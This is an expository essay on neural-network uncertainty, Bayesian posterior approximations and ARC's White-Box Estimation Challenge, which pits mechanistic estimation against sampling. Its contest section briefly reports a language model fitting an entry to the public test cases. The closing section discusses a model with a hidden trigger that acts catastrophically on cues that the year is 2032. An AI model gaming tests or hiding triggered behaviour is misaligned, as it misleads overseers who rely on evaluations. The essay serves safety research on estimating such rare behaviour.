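Suppose the last layer of a classifier receives the features 1 and 2 and computes a single logit, which the logistic function turns into the probability that the right answer is "yes". Under the posterior, the two weights are independent Gaussians with variances 1 and 0.5, and the mean logit is 1. The features are fixed, so the variance of the logit is 1²·1 + 2²·0.5 = 3.

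With the weights at their means, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.731. To average over the weights, one can use an approximation due to David MacKay, a close relative of the formula given earlier for a choice between two outputs. It shrinks the mean logit m to

m/√(1 + πs²/8) = 1/√(1 + 3π/8) = 0.678,

where s² is the variance of the logit. The logistic function of 0.678 is 0.663, and numerical integration gives 0.660. The average is lower than 0.731 because the logistic function flattens out at high values, so raising the logit from 1 adds less probability than lowering it by the same amount removes.

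The correction matters more for extreme inputs. If both features are ten times as large, the mean logit is 10 and its variance is 300. The mean weights then give "yes" a probability of 0.99995, while MacKay's approximation gives about 0.71.

People often confuse uncertainty about whether a network's answer is right with uncertainty about what answer it will give. In the example, these are different numbers:

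| Question | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| What will the network with the mean weights answer? | 1 |
| What would a network drawn from the posterior answer? | 0.72 |
| What is the right answer, judging by the mean weights alone? | 0.73 |
| What is the right answer, averaging over the weights? | 0.66 |

The first number is 1 because that network's logit is always 1 on this input, and the network outputs "yes" whenever the logit is positive. The second is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 1 and variance 3 is positive.

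We can be almost certain of a network's output while being completely uncertain about the outcome it predicts. If someone trains a network to predict fair coin tosses, for example, every well-trained copy will give heads a probability of about one half. A predictable output can also be wrong, because copies trained on the same mislabelled data may all make the same mistake.

Bayesian papers usually divide uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right weights, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the labels. Neither is uncertainty about what a network with known weights will output. When researchers test whether a Bayesian method is calibrated, they nearly always compare its probabilities with the true labels. A good result therefore shows that the method's probabilities match how often its answers are right. It doesn't show whether the method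 can predict a network's outputs, which is what someone needs to estimate how often a deployed model will write something harmful.

### Approximating the posterior

The posterior of a real network is too complicated to write down, so all practical methods simplify it. Wilson gives 30 million as a typical number of weights, and even a Gaussian over that many has about 450 trillion distinct variances and covariances.

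The Laplace approximation centers a Gaussian on the trained weights. Its covariance is the inverse of the curvature matrix, which contains the second derivatives of the negative log posterior. In directions where the loss curves sharply, small changes to the weights make the fit much worse, so the variance is small. Curvatures of 1 and 2, with no interaction between the weights, would give the variances of 1 and 0.5 in the example.

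The method assumes that training reached a peak of the posterior and that the posterior is roughly Gaussian around it. According to Miani's doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), the curvature matrix of a real network usually has some negative directions, so it cannot define a Gaussian. Practitioners replace it with the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which amounts to treating the network as a linear function of its weights. But when the original, non-linear network uses weights drawn from the resulting Gaussian, its predictions often fit even the training data badly. The linearized Laplace approximation avoids this mismatch by using the linear version for predictions too.

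The approximation also depends on an arbitrary choice among weights that compute the same function. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged but changes the curvature, and therefore the Gaussian. David (2025), in *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, replaces the Gaussian with a tube-shaped distribution that follows the valley of equally good weights. On two image datasets, he reports calibration at least as good as an ensemble's with a fifth of the training compute.

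Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions and searches for the member q that has the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. This is equivalent to maximising

E_q[log p(D|w)] − KL(q‖prior),

where the first term rewards fitting the data and the second penalises moving away from the prior. If q is Gaussian, its best inverse covariance is the curvature averaged over q itself, whereas Laplace uses the curvature at a single point.

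To save computation, most people make the weights independent under q. If two weights really have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, the best independent approximation gives each a variance of only 0.36. The variance of their sum is then 0.72 instead of 3.6. Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argue that this matters less in deep networks than it seems to. They prove that a deep network with independent weights can produce output distributions similar to those of a shallower network with correlated weights, and support this with experiments.

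A deep ensemble is a simpler method that trains several copies of the network from different random starting weights and averages their predicted probabilities. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, interpret this as an approximation to the Bayesian average that uses a few good points from different regions of the posterior, whereas a Laplace approximation covers a single region. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes ensembles as the empirical state of the art for large models, although they require training and storing every copy.

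An ensemble is also the most direct way to predict a retrained copy, since its members are retrained copies. But five copies provide little evidence about unusual behaviour. If none of the five shows a behaviour, up to 45 per cent of further copies could still show it, at 95 per cent confidence.

### Carrying random weights through a layer

Once a forecaster has a distribution over weights, the simplest way to get a distribution over outputs is to draw many sets of weights and run the network with each. Covariance propagation can often replace the sampling. For a pre-activation with independent inputs x and independent weights w, Angelini, Bouaynaya and Rasool (2023), in *Variational Density Propagation Continual Learning*, use the variance

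Σ (μ_w²σ_x² + μ_x²σ_w² + σ_x²σ_w²) + σ_b²,

where μ and σ² are means and variances, b is the bias, and the sum runs over the inputs. The first term is the contribution of random inputs. The second is the contribution of random weights, and it gives the 3 in the example. The third appears only when both are random.

Angelini and colleagues replace the non-linear function with its tangent at the mean, which can be very inaccurate. For a ReLU whose pre-activation has mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1, the tangent is flat, so the estimated output is 0 with no variance. The output's true mean is 0.35 and its true standard deviation is 0.55. Wright and colleagues avoid this error by using their exact formulas for the ReLU, which they also use to train Bayesian networks, but they still treat every pre-activation as Gaussian.

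Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*, remove the Gaussian assumption for one layer. The characteristic function of a random quantity X is E[e^(itX)], viewed as a function of t. It determines the whole distribution of X, and the characteristic function of a sum of independent quantities is the product of theirs. The calculation has four steps:

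1. For each hidden unit, multiply the characteristic functions of its incoming weights and bias, after scaling each weight by its input. This gives the characteristic function of the pre-activation z.
2. Apply the ReLU. The result is P(z ≤ 0) plus the part of E[e^(itz)] that comes from positive values of z. For Gaussian weights there is a formula for this, and for other distributions a computer can evaluate it numerically.
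3. Scale each unit by its output weight and multiply the characteristic functions of all the units.
4. Convert the product into a probability density with an inverse Fourier transform.

The answer is exact up to numerical error if the input and the output weights are fixed and the weights into different units are independent. The calculation would not work with a second random layer, because that layer's units would share random inputs. Thompson and colleagues say their method's greatest limitation is that it can't track correlations between activations. They use it for a single Bayesian layer on top of an ordinary network.

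The Gaussian assumption causes the largest errors when the output depends on units that rarely switch on. If a pre-activation has mean −3 and standard deviation 1, the activation exceeds 0.5 about twice in 10,000 draws of the weights. A Gaussian with the activation's mean and variance would give this a probability of almost zero, because 0.5 is about 35 standard deviations above the mean.

Thompson and colleagues tested this on French motor insurance claims, using a network with two hidden layers of 16 units. For high-risk drivers, the 2019 propagation method of Anqi Wu, Nowozin and colleagues gave claims above 80,000 euros a probability 100 million times lower than the exact calculation did. Sampling with 1,000 draws of the weights gave a probability that was too low by the same factor, and it agreed with the exact calculation only after 100 billion draws.

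That agreement shows that the method carries the distribution over weights through the layer correctly, but judging whether the distribution is a good one takes a comparison with real claims. On claims left out of training, the new method gave the actual amounts a probability density about 7 to 12 per cent higher, on geometric average, than its rivals did. For the largest 0.1 per cent of claims, it was more than 10¹⁷ times as high. On eight standard regression data sets, the method tied for second place with a simpler one that tracks only variances, slightly behind an ensemble of five networks.

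### How well calibrated the methods are

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps. A model that assigns 90 per cent confidence to every prediction and is right 80 per cent of the time has an error of 10 percentage points.

Thompson and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes. They attached each method to the same frozen image network, and accuracy hardly varied between methods.

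| Method | Error on CIFAR-100 | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.6% | 2.5% |
| Characteristic functions | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Variational, with sampled weights | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| Covariance propagation | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Ensemble | 8.4% | 3.2% |
| Laplace, last layer only | 29.3% | 1.3% |

The Laplace approximation was the best method on one data set and by far the worst on the other. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary network was better calibrated than five of the eight alternatives. The ensemble did poorly, but its members shared the same frozen network and differed only in the layers on top, so this result is weak evidence against ensembles of fully retrained networks.

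With language models, researchers mostly apply these methods to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports tests of Llama-2-7B on six sets of commonsense questions. On the smallest set, Laplace reduced the calibration error, but so did temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant and needs no posterior. On the same set, the accuracy of a variational method that samples weights fell almost to chance. In one test in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026), Laplace cut the calibration error from 6.5 to 3.4 per cent but also reduced accuracy from 82.2 to 80.9 per cent. A Gaussian fitted to the weights that training passed through cut the error to 4.0 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

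Averaging over a posterior doesn't always help. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) evaluates networks that take a whole table of data as input on 170 classification data sets. The smallest network's accuracy was 80.73 per cent with its mean weights and 80.77 per cent when averaged over 32 draws from a variational posterior. The average log-probability of the correct labels was slightly lower with the draws.

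### Infinitely wide random networks

The distribution over outputs becomes simple for one kind of distribution over weights, that of the wide random network discussed at the start. This network has n inputs, one hidden layer of n ReLU units, and weights drawn with mean 0 and variance 2/n. At a fixed, typical input, the output is a sum of n independent random terms, so its distribution over random weights approaches a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2 as n grows. The outputs at several inputs become jointly Gaussian.

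A distribution over functions with this property is a Gaussian process. Radford Neal established the connection in the 1990s for networks with one hidden layer, and other researchers later extended it to deeper networks.

From the limit, we can work out how outputs will vary across an ensemble of untrained networks without creating any of them. For two typical inputs at right angles to each other, the outputs have covariance 2·0.56², or 0.64, and therefore a correlation of 0.32. We can also condition on training data with the formula used earlier for a partial measurement of a layer. This gives the exact predictive distribution of an infinitely wide Bayesian network when the labels have Gaussian noise.

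But the limit gives only the spread of outputs across networks, not where a particular network lies within it, as with the mean output discussed at the start. Running the network once hardly helps. If its output at one input is 2, the prediction at an input at right angles moves from 0 to 0.64, and the standard deviation falls only from 1.41 to 1.34. The limit does not use the network's weights, which would determine the output.

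### Do weight posteriors in large models mean anything?

*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel et al., 2020) used careful Monte Carlo methods to sample the posteriors of popular deep networks and found that their predictions were systematically worse than those of simpler methods. "Cold" posteriors, made by raising the posterior to a power above 1, worked better. Squaring a Gaussian posterior halves every variance, which in the worked example would move the probability of "yes" from 0.663 to 0.689.

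The improvement from narrowing the posterior is a problem for the Bayesian approach. If the prior and likelihood are right, narrowing should make predictions worse on average. Either the prior or likelihood is wrong, or the posterior was computed inaccurately.

In a blog post, Gelada and Buckman blame the prior. They compare two networks that both fit the training data perfectly. One gives correct answers on new inputs, while the other gives wrong answers because it has also learned some wrongly labelled examples. Both have a likelihood of 1, so Bayes' theorem leaves the ratio of their probabilities as it was in the prior. If the prior gives them similar probabilities, so does the posterior, however much data both networks fit. Gelada and Buckman suspect, in a part of the argument they label as speculation, that the usual Gaussian priors do this, because training moves the weights only a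 little and a smooth density is nearly the same at nearby points. They accept that Bayesian networks generalise in practice, and suggest that the approximations, rather than the true posterior, may be responsible.

Wilson replies that the prior over functions matters, and that the architecture shapes it. A function's prior probability depends on the density of the prior over the weights and on the volume of weight settings that compute the function. Even if the density is the same everywhere, a good function is 1,000 times as probable as a bad one when its settings fill 1,000 times the volume. Wilson argues that the settings for functions that generalise do fill much more volume. A network's ability to fit random labels shows only that the prior allows functions that fit them, and those functions may still be very improbable.

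This reply answers the argument about nearby weights, but it depends on an empirical claim about volumes, which are hard to measure. The evidence from changing the prior is mixed. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) reports that weights are heavy-tailed in trained fully connected networks and correlated between neighbouring positions in image networks. Priors with these features reduced the advantage of cold posteriors in fully connected networks but slightly increased it in ResNets, a common type of image network.

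Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, questioned the computation instead. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive method that follows simulated motion through the space of weights, and found that they did not need a cold posterior. The width of the prior made little difference. Ensembles came closer to the sampled predictions than the usual variational approximations did, but still differed from them.

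Lucius Bushnaq doubts that the samples came from the true posterior. In *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, he points to the paper's own check, which compares variation between separate runs of the sampler with variation within each run. Most predictions passed, but some weights failed badly. Bushnaq thinks the runs spent too much time in small regions of good weights and too little in large ones. Like Wilson, he expects the large regions to contain the functions that generalise best.

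For predictions, agreement between runs on the outputs matters more than agreement on the weights. Wilson argues that a good average does not need faithful samples. But runs that make the same mistake will also agree, so Bushnaq's explanation remains possible. Izmailov and colleagues also found that their more accurate posteriors did surprisingly badly when the test inputs differed from the training inputs, which is when people particularly want a warning.

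The approximations for large models are much cruder than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Miani, who favours the Bayesian approach, writes that at scale it "over-promises but under-delivers", because rich distributions take too much computation and simple ones improve little on a single set of weights. Wilson replies to critics that ordinary training is also an approximation to the posterior, and the crudest one. That is a fair defence of averaging over several weight settings, but it doesn't show that the resulting distribution describes anything beyond the predictions that people have checked against labels. In the LoRA tests on language models, the distribution covered only the small added matrices and treated the billions of original weights as known.

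## Checking a prediction against sampling at equal cost

Calculating a network's mean output from its weights is useful only if it is more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation. The Alignment Research Center's White-Box Estimation Challenge tests this on ReLU networks with random weights. The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers, Phase 1 used networks 32 layers deep and 256 units wide, and Phase 2 uses networks 16 layers deep and 1,024 units wide.

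Phase 2 accepts entries until 17 October 2026, so it has no official results yet. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. But AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on new networks at the time and had not announced the winners. The scores below come from provisional public leaderboards and from contestants' write-ups, most of them produced with the help of language models. On these figures, sampling did best on the deep, narrow networks of Phase 1, and calculation is far ahead on the wider, shallower networks of Phase 2.

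### The procedure

Contestants must predict the mean activation of every unit in the last layer when the inputs are standard Gaussian. Nobody has a formula for these means, so AIcrowd runs each network on many random inputs and treats the averages as the true values. The first layer's means do have an exact formula. Two contestants compared them with AIcrowd's first-layer averages and worked out that AIcrowd uses about a billion inputs per network.

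A program called flopscope counts the arithmetic operations each method performs, so faster hardware gives no advantage. In Phase 1 the budget was 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations per network. One run of the network takes about 2·32·256² operations, or 4.2 million, so the budget allows about 65,000 runs. If a method exceeds its budget on a network, AIcrowd scores it as if it had predicted zero for every unit.

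The score is the mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the compute budget used. Lower is better. Any fraction below 10 per cent counts as 10 per cent. Above that minimum, plain sampling gets the same score however many runs it uses, because halving the runs doubles the error and halves the computation. One contestant put the variance of a single run at about 0.0405, which gives a score of 0.0405/65,000, or 6.2 × 10⁻⁷. AIcrowd's own sampler scored 6.47 × 10⁻⁷. Dividing the sampler's score by an entry's score gives how many times the entry's computation sampling would need to reach the same error.

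The ground truth also contains sampling error. With a billion runs, its mean squared error is about 0.0405/10⁹, or 4 × 10⁻¹¹, thousands of times smaller than the errors of the best documented Phase 1 entries.

A comparison needs more than one network. The entry by skye_nygaard (2026) did 14 times better on its best network than on its worst. AIcrowd therefore averages over many networks, and it will decide the prizes on networks that no contestant has seen. If two entries finish close together, it will generate more networks to decide between them.

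### When the method states its own uncertainty

The contest scores only the estimates, but a forecaster also needs to know how far to trust them. If a method gives a standard deviation with each estimate, one can check its calibration by dividing each error by the stated standard deviation, squaring the result and averaging over many estimates. The average should be 1. An average of 4 means the errors are typically twice as large as the standard deviations imply. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, about 95 per cent of the true values should lie within 1.96 stated standard deviations of the estimates.

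Sampling passes this check in Phase 1. The predicted mean squared error was 6.24 × 10⁻⁷ and the observed error was 6.47 × 10⁻⁷, or 1.04 times as large, so the predicted standard deviation was about 2 per cent too small. A calculated estimate has no comparable formula for its error, so its designer has to learn the typical error from other networks and then test that figure on new ones.

The 256 outputs of one network are not 256 independent tests. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey of the write-ups, reports that one analytic method had 68 per cent of its final error in only six of the 256 dimensions. If such a method is wrong about one output, it will probably be wrong about many others, so the number of networks tested matters more than the number of outputs.

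A method can also be calibrated on average but not on particular networks. If it gives the same standard deviation for every network, that value may be too large for easy networks and too small for hard ones. To test for this, one can group the networks by a feature the method can compute in advance, such as the calculated variance of the last layer, and repeat the check within each group.

### How sampling led Phase 1

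The best documented entries replaced random inputs with evenly spread ones. The contest's networks have no biases, so doubling an input doubles every activation. The mean output is therefore the average length of a Gaussian input multiplied by the average output over all inputs of length 1. The first average has an exact formula, so only the second, an average over directions, has to be estimated.

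A spherical design is a finite set of directions over which every polynomial up to some degree has the same average as over the whole sphere. The six corners of a regular hexagon are a design on the circle up to degree five. For example, the average of x⁴ is 3/8 over both the corners and the circle. The average of x⁶ is 0.344 over the corners but 0.313 over the circle, so the design isn't exact at degree six. A ReLU network isn't a polynomial, but a design still removes the sampling error from the network's low-degree components.

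In 256 dimensions, several contestants used a design of 66,048 directions, made up of 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. Any two directions from different sets have an inner product of 1/16 or −1/16, so directions from different sets are never close together. In one team's tests, random Gaussian inputs gave 2.36 times the error of 128 such sets. The entry by skye_nygaard used this design and scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ with 64 per cent of the budget, about four times better than plain sampling.

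A contestant called kaileh57 gave a computer-checked proof that, averaged over infinitely wide random networks of the same depth, no fixed set of at most 66,048 directions with non-negative weights can reduce this design's error by more than 0.023 per cent. Any large improvement has to come from runs that use less compute or from using the particular network's own weights.

Pruning reduces the computation each run needs. The program first runs the network on a small sample, finds the units that never or almost never fire, and leaves them out of the main calculation. One contestant could safely drop units that fired in fewer than about 8 of 1,024 trial runs. Raising the threshold to 16 saved little computation and doubled the error, because units that rarely fire can still have a large effect on the output.

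The calculated statistics from earlier sections can correct the sampled estimate. Suppose a unit in layer 9 averages 0.52 over the sampled inputs, but its calculated mean is 0.50. If the output tends to rise half as much as this unit does, the sample's average output is probably about 0.01 too high. Statisticians call this kind of correction a control variate. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* used layer 9 this way and subtracted three-quarters of the indicated correction. This reduced the error by 17.6 per cent on average and improved the estimate on 34 of 50 networks.

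Deeper layers are more closely related to the output, but their calculated means are less accurate. Another contestant found that a correction at layer 24 would remove 45 per cent of the error if the true means were known. With ordinary calculated means, corrections became less useful at deeper layers.

| Phase 1 method | Score (× 10⁻⁷) | Computation sampling would need, relative to the method |
|---|---|---|
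| Covariance propagation | 66.2 | 0.1 |
| Learned propagation | 19.5 | 0.3 |
| Third cumulants and a simplified fourth | 16.5 | 0.4 |
| Plain sampling | 6.47 | 1 |
| Spherical design | 1.55 | 4 |
| Design with pruning | 0.97 | 7 |
| Design with pruning and layer-9 correction | 0.91 | 7 |
| Leading entry, method unpublished | 0.18 | 35 |

All the purely analytic entries in the table scored worse than plain sampling. The covariance propagation figure comes from *[Phase 1 write-up] Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, whose team switched to sampling. *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* reports a score of 9.97 × 10⁻⁷ for a chain of formulas with fitted corrections, which is about 50 per cent worse than plain sampling. The simplest correction, multiplying the result of covariance propagation by about 0.992, was also one of the most effective. It cut the error to a third, but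 nobody has derived that number from theory.

Other hybrids sampled most of the network and calculated the rest. The entry described in *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* sampled the first 31 layers and used formulas for the last one. According to the first edition of jamesrahenry's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, an entry of this kind scored 4.98 × 10⁻⁷, much worse than the designs.

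The leaderboard rewards accuracy, but the Alignment Research Center also wants methods that explain the answer. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* announce separate prizes for ideas and state a preference for mechanistic methods over heavy sampling and finely tuned constants.

### What perfect formulas could gain

An oracle test checks whether better formulas could have made an estimator as accurate as sampling with the same compute. The tester replaces one of the estimator's internal quantities with its true value, obtained from a very long sampling run, and scores the result. No formula for that quantity can be more accurate than the true value, so the score limits how much any such formula could improve the estimator.

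The contestant trim_qewas applied this test to covariance propagation. With the true mean and covariance supplied at every layer, errors cannot build up, and the only error left comes from treating the last pre-activations as Gaussian. The score was 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 12 times better than plain sampling but less than twice as good as the best documented entry. A similar test in keenanpepper's *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* left a mean squared error of 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, which would score 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ at the minimum charge of 10 per cent of the budget. The contestant estimates that all the remaining work on such methods would improve the score by only about a factor of two.

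Adding the true skewness and kurtosis of each unit lowered trim_qewas's score to 8.2 × 10⁻⁹. A later essay by jamesrahenry, *predicting a network without running*, concludes that even this score would barely have tied for second place, so formulas of this type lose Phase 1. But trim_qewas made the comparison before AIcrowd removed two suspicious scores from the top of the leaderboard. The best remaining score is 1.85 × 10⁻⁸, more than twice as high as 8.2 × 10⁻⁹. The tests therefore show that mean and covariance are not enough to win at this width and depth, but methods that also track higher cumulants accurately might still win.

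An oracle test can mislead if the estimator contains tuned constants. When trim_qewas put the true variances into a tuned estimator, the estimator's answer became 8.5 times worse, because the constants had been compensating for errors in the calculated variances. The result is a real limit only if the tester refits the constants or the estimator has none.

Contestants also applied the test to sampling. Each of the 129 sets of directions gives its own estimate of the output, and the usual method averages them equally. One contestant instead used the true answer to choose the weights in this average separately for each network. The error fell about fivefold, even on outputs he had not used to choose the weights. The best weights he could choose without the true answer reduced the error by only 1 per cent. The leading entry's error is also about five times lower than the standard design's, so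 jamesrahenry suspects that its author has found a way to choose such weights. The author has not published the method.

### Where calculation overtakes sampling

The theorems of Wu and colleagues favour cumulant propagation over sampling on wide random networks, but they keep the depth fixed while the width grows, so they do not rule out cumulant propagation losing to sampling at 32 layers and width 256. When keenanpepper asked whether the loss was due to the width or the depth, jamesrahenry replied with a map of both.

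The map compares covariance propagation, without fitted constants, with plain sampling. At width n, covariance propagation takes about as much computation as 2n runs of the network, so sampling uses 2n runs. Each number is covariance propagation's mean squared error divided by sampling's, so a value below 1 means covariance propagation has the lower error.

| Hidden layers | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
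|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 24 | 2.70 | 1.20 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 2.68 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 0.78 |

These are medians, because a few networks have errors large enough to dominate an average. The numbers for the deepest networks are still noisy. For the Phase 1 size, the ratio was 1.04, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.38, so the two methods are about equal.

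Much of the pattern follows from Wu and colleagues' informal error estimate, in which the error of covariance propagation through L hidden layers of width n grows like (L/n)². On the same scale, sampling with 2n runs has an error of 1/(2n). The ratio of propagation error to sampling error should therefore grow like L²/n, halving when the width doubles and quadrupling when the depth doubles. At 16 layers, the ratio falls from 0.37 to 0.21 to 0.12 as the width increases from 256 to 512 to 1,024. At width 1,024, it rises from 0.03 to 0.12 as the depth increases from 8 to 16 layers. Narrow, very deep networks do not follow this pattern.

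Covariance propagation is level with sampling on this map but ten times worse on the Phase 1 leaderboard, because the score treats every method as using at least 10 per cent of the compute budget. Covariance propagation uses less than 1 per cent. This treatment is reasonable if the aim is the best answer within the budget, since sampling can use the remaining computation for more runs and covariance propagation has no way to use it. Propagating higher cumulants would be the natural way to use it, but at 32 layers one contestant found that propagating third cumulants was no more accurate than multiplying by 0.992, which took 500 times less computation.

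For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive. The budget again covers about 65,000 runs. According to 504aldo's *Everything we tried*, pure sampling scores about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ on these networks. The covariance propagation example that AIcrowd gives contestants scored 3.9 × 10⁻⁷, and 504aldo's own estimator scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, about 220 times better than sampling.

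That estimator builds on the factorized algorithm of Wu and colleagues for third cumulants. In its original form, the algorithm would need 3.7 times the budget. Each layer adds a contribution to the third cumulants, and later layers transform it. After a few layers, the contribution lies mostly in a few directions, so 504aldo compressed the older contributions. Dropping them instead made the error at least six times larger. The estimator also needs some fourth cumulants, which would take too much computation to carry through the layers. 504aldo replaced most of them with a multiple of the covariance, using one fitted number per layer, and this roughly halved the error.

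Part of the 220-fold advantage comes from a faster way of multiplying matrices, which sampling could also use. The last version without it scored 7.8 × 10⁻⁹, about 150 times better than sampling. If the refinements that improved sampling by a factor of seven in Phase 1 worked equally well here, sampling would still be about 20 times worse than that version. On 10 September the leading entry scored about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, and its author had not published the method.

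A weighted average of covariance propagation and sampling can help when neither is much more accurate than the other. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a Phase 2 entry that gives covariance propagation a weight of 0.75 and sampling a weight of 0.25. The entry scored 3.04 × 10⁻⁷ on a public set of 100 networks, about 25 per cent better than its baseline. Independent errors would produce this gain if sampling's mean squared error were three times that of covariance propagation, since 0.75² + 3·0.25² = 0.75.

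The result of the comparison also depends on the budget, because sampling keeps improving with more runs, while a formula with a fixed number of cumulants does not. When trim_qewas refitted a Phase 1 hybrid for a budget 64 times larger, the best weight for the analytic part was zero.

### How such a test can mislead

Contestants can tune a method to the networks on the public leaderboard. In Phase 1, AIcrowd ran every entry on 50 public networks and 50 hidden ones. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to an entry that used exactly the same number of operations on every hidden network but varying numbers on the public ones, which would be very unlikely by chance. Contestants can also tune to the public networks unintentionally. While adjusting how much to prune, kaileh57 found settings that improved the score on the development networks and worsened it on others. Another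 contestant reported that a language model had fitted an entry to the public test cases, and that a second model discovered this in an audit.

Re-running the entries on new networks is the remedy, and the main reason to treat the public scores as provisional. The two scores AIcrowd removed, 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, were far lower than any published method could explain, and nobody has published an account of how they arose.

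Errors in counting computation can be just as damaging. The Alignment Research Center warned contestants at the start that people could hack the counting program. When an entry called one array-multiplication routine in an unusual way, the program counted the multiplications but not the additions, so the entry could do roughly twice as many runs within the computation limit. The contestant who found this reported it and declared his own score of 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ invalid, though it would otherwise have beaten the best documented entry.

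Phase 1 also allowed computation outside the counting program and converted the time it took into a number of operations. In one entry, this computation took 0.4 per cent of the running time but accounted for 12 per cent of the operations charged, so small variations in timing could change the score. Phase 2 bans such computation. Later in the discussion that marius_binner had started, an organiser told two other contestants that AIcrowd would fix further counting problems and re-evaluate the affected entries before contestants choose their final ones.

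A careless implementation can make a method look worse than it is. keenanpepper trained a network to carry statistics from layer to layer, and found only after submitting it that its central component used 61 per cent of the counted computation and barely affected the predictions. Removing that component would have improved the score from 1.95 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

The 50 test networks on the Phase 1 leaderboard may also be unusually easy. When keenanpepper drew random groups of 50 from the full public set, only 0.19 per cent of these groups had an average error as low as the leaderboard group's. The hard networks missing from the leaderboard accounted for about 36 per cent of the error on the full set. Scores on new networks may therefore be worse, and the ranking may change if some methods handle hard networks better than others.

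The write-ups are a selected sample too. One contestant looked at 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 scored better than his own, and nearly all of those 864 had no public description. Readers can learn from the write-ups which published methods worked, but not whether the unpublished ones work in the same way.

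## Trained networks and the structure that breaks the assumptions

The networks in the contest and in the theorems on cumulant propagation all have random weights. Training removes the properties of random weights that these methods depend on.

One of these properties is that errors mostly cancel. Suppose a layer has 256 units, the calculated mean of each is wrong by 0.01, and a unit in the next layer sums their activations with weights of size 1/16. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the signs of the errors, the next unit's calculated mean is typically off by 0.01. If every weight has the same sign as the error it multiplies, the mean is off by 0.16. Training adjusts the weights in response to the activations, so there is no longer reason to expect unrelated signs.

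Training can also make the neglected cumulants large. Suppose three quantities inside a network, X, Y and Z, are each equally likely to be +1 or −1. X and Y are independent, and training has made Z equal to XY. All the means and covariances are zero, but the third cumulant κ[X, Y, Z], which here is the average of XYZ, is 1. A later unit computes ReLU(X + Y + Z − 2), which is 1 if all three are +1 and 0 otherwise. Its true mean is 1/4. If training had made Z equal to −XY, the three could never all be +1, and the mean would be 0. Covariance propagation estimates 0.107 in both cases.

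Tracking third cumulants would help here, but the same construction can be extended to more variables. If ten signs are random except that their product is always +1, any nine of them are independent, so every cumulant linking different signs is zero below tenth order. A full table of tenth-order cumulants at width 256 would have about 10²⁴ entries.

### A rare output with three conditions

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a case in which understanding a network's structure makes the probability of a rare output easy to estimate. A detector classifies an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds on one input in a million, and someone who has studied the model, the detector and the inputs knows that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one, but ARC estimates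 that measuring the three probabilities separately would take roughly 3 million.

This estimate can be far too low if the conditions share a cause. Hilton imagines a model that does something terrible if three neurons fire at once, each responding to a different detail in a document, such as the president's name. If the details are all signs that the year is 2032, they might be unrelated in documents that testers have made up at random, but a real newspaper from 2032 would contain all of them.

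Suppose that one input in 10 million is such a newspaper, and that the conditions are otherwise independent. Each condition can still hold once in a million inputs, but the probability of a catastrophe is now 10⁻⁷, or 100 billion times the independent estimate, even though the correlation between any two conditions is only 0.1. If the shared cause occurred just once in a trillion inputs, the correlations would be only about 10⁻⁶, but the probability of a catastrophe would still be about a million times the independent estimate.

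Knowing the correlations exactly would not determine the probability of a catastrophe. A correlation of 0.1 means that each pair of conditions holds together on about one input in 10 million. The probability of a catastrophe could then be anything from zero, if the third condition always fails when the other two hold, to about 10⁻⁷.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC wants to give the estimator a description of the network's structure, which it calls an explanation. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, with a suitable explanation, a mechanistic estimate (one deduced from the weights) can always do as well as sampling.

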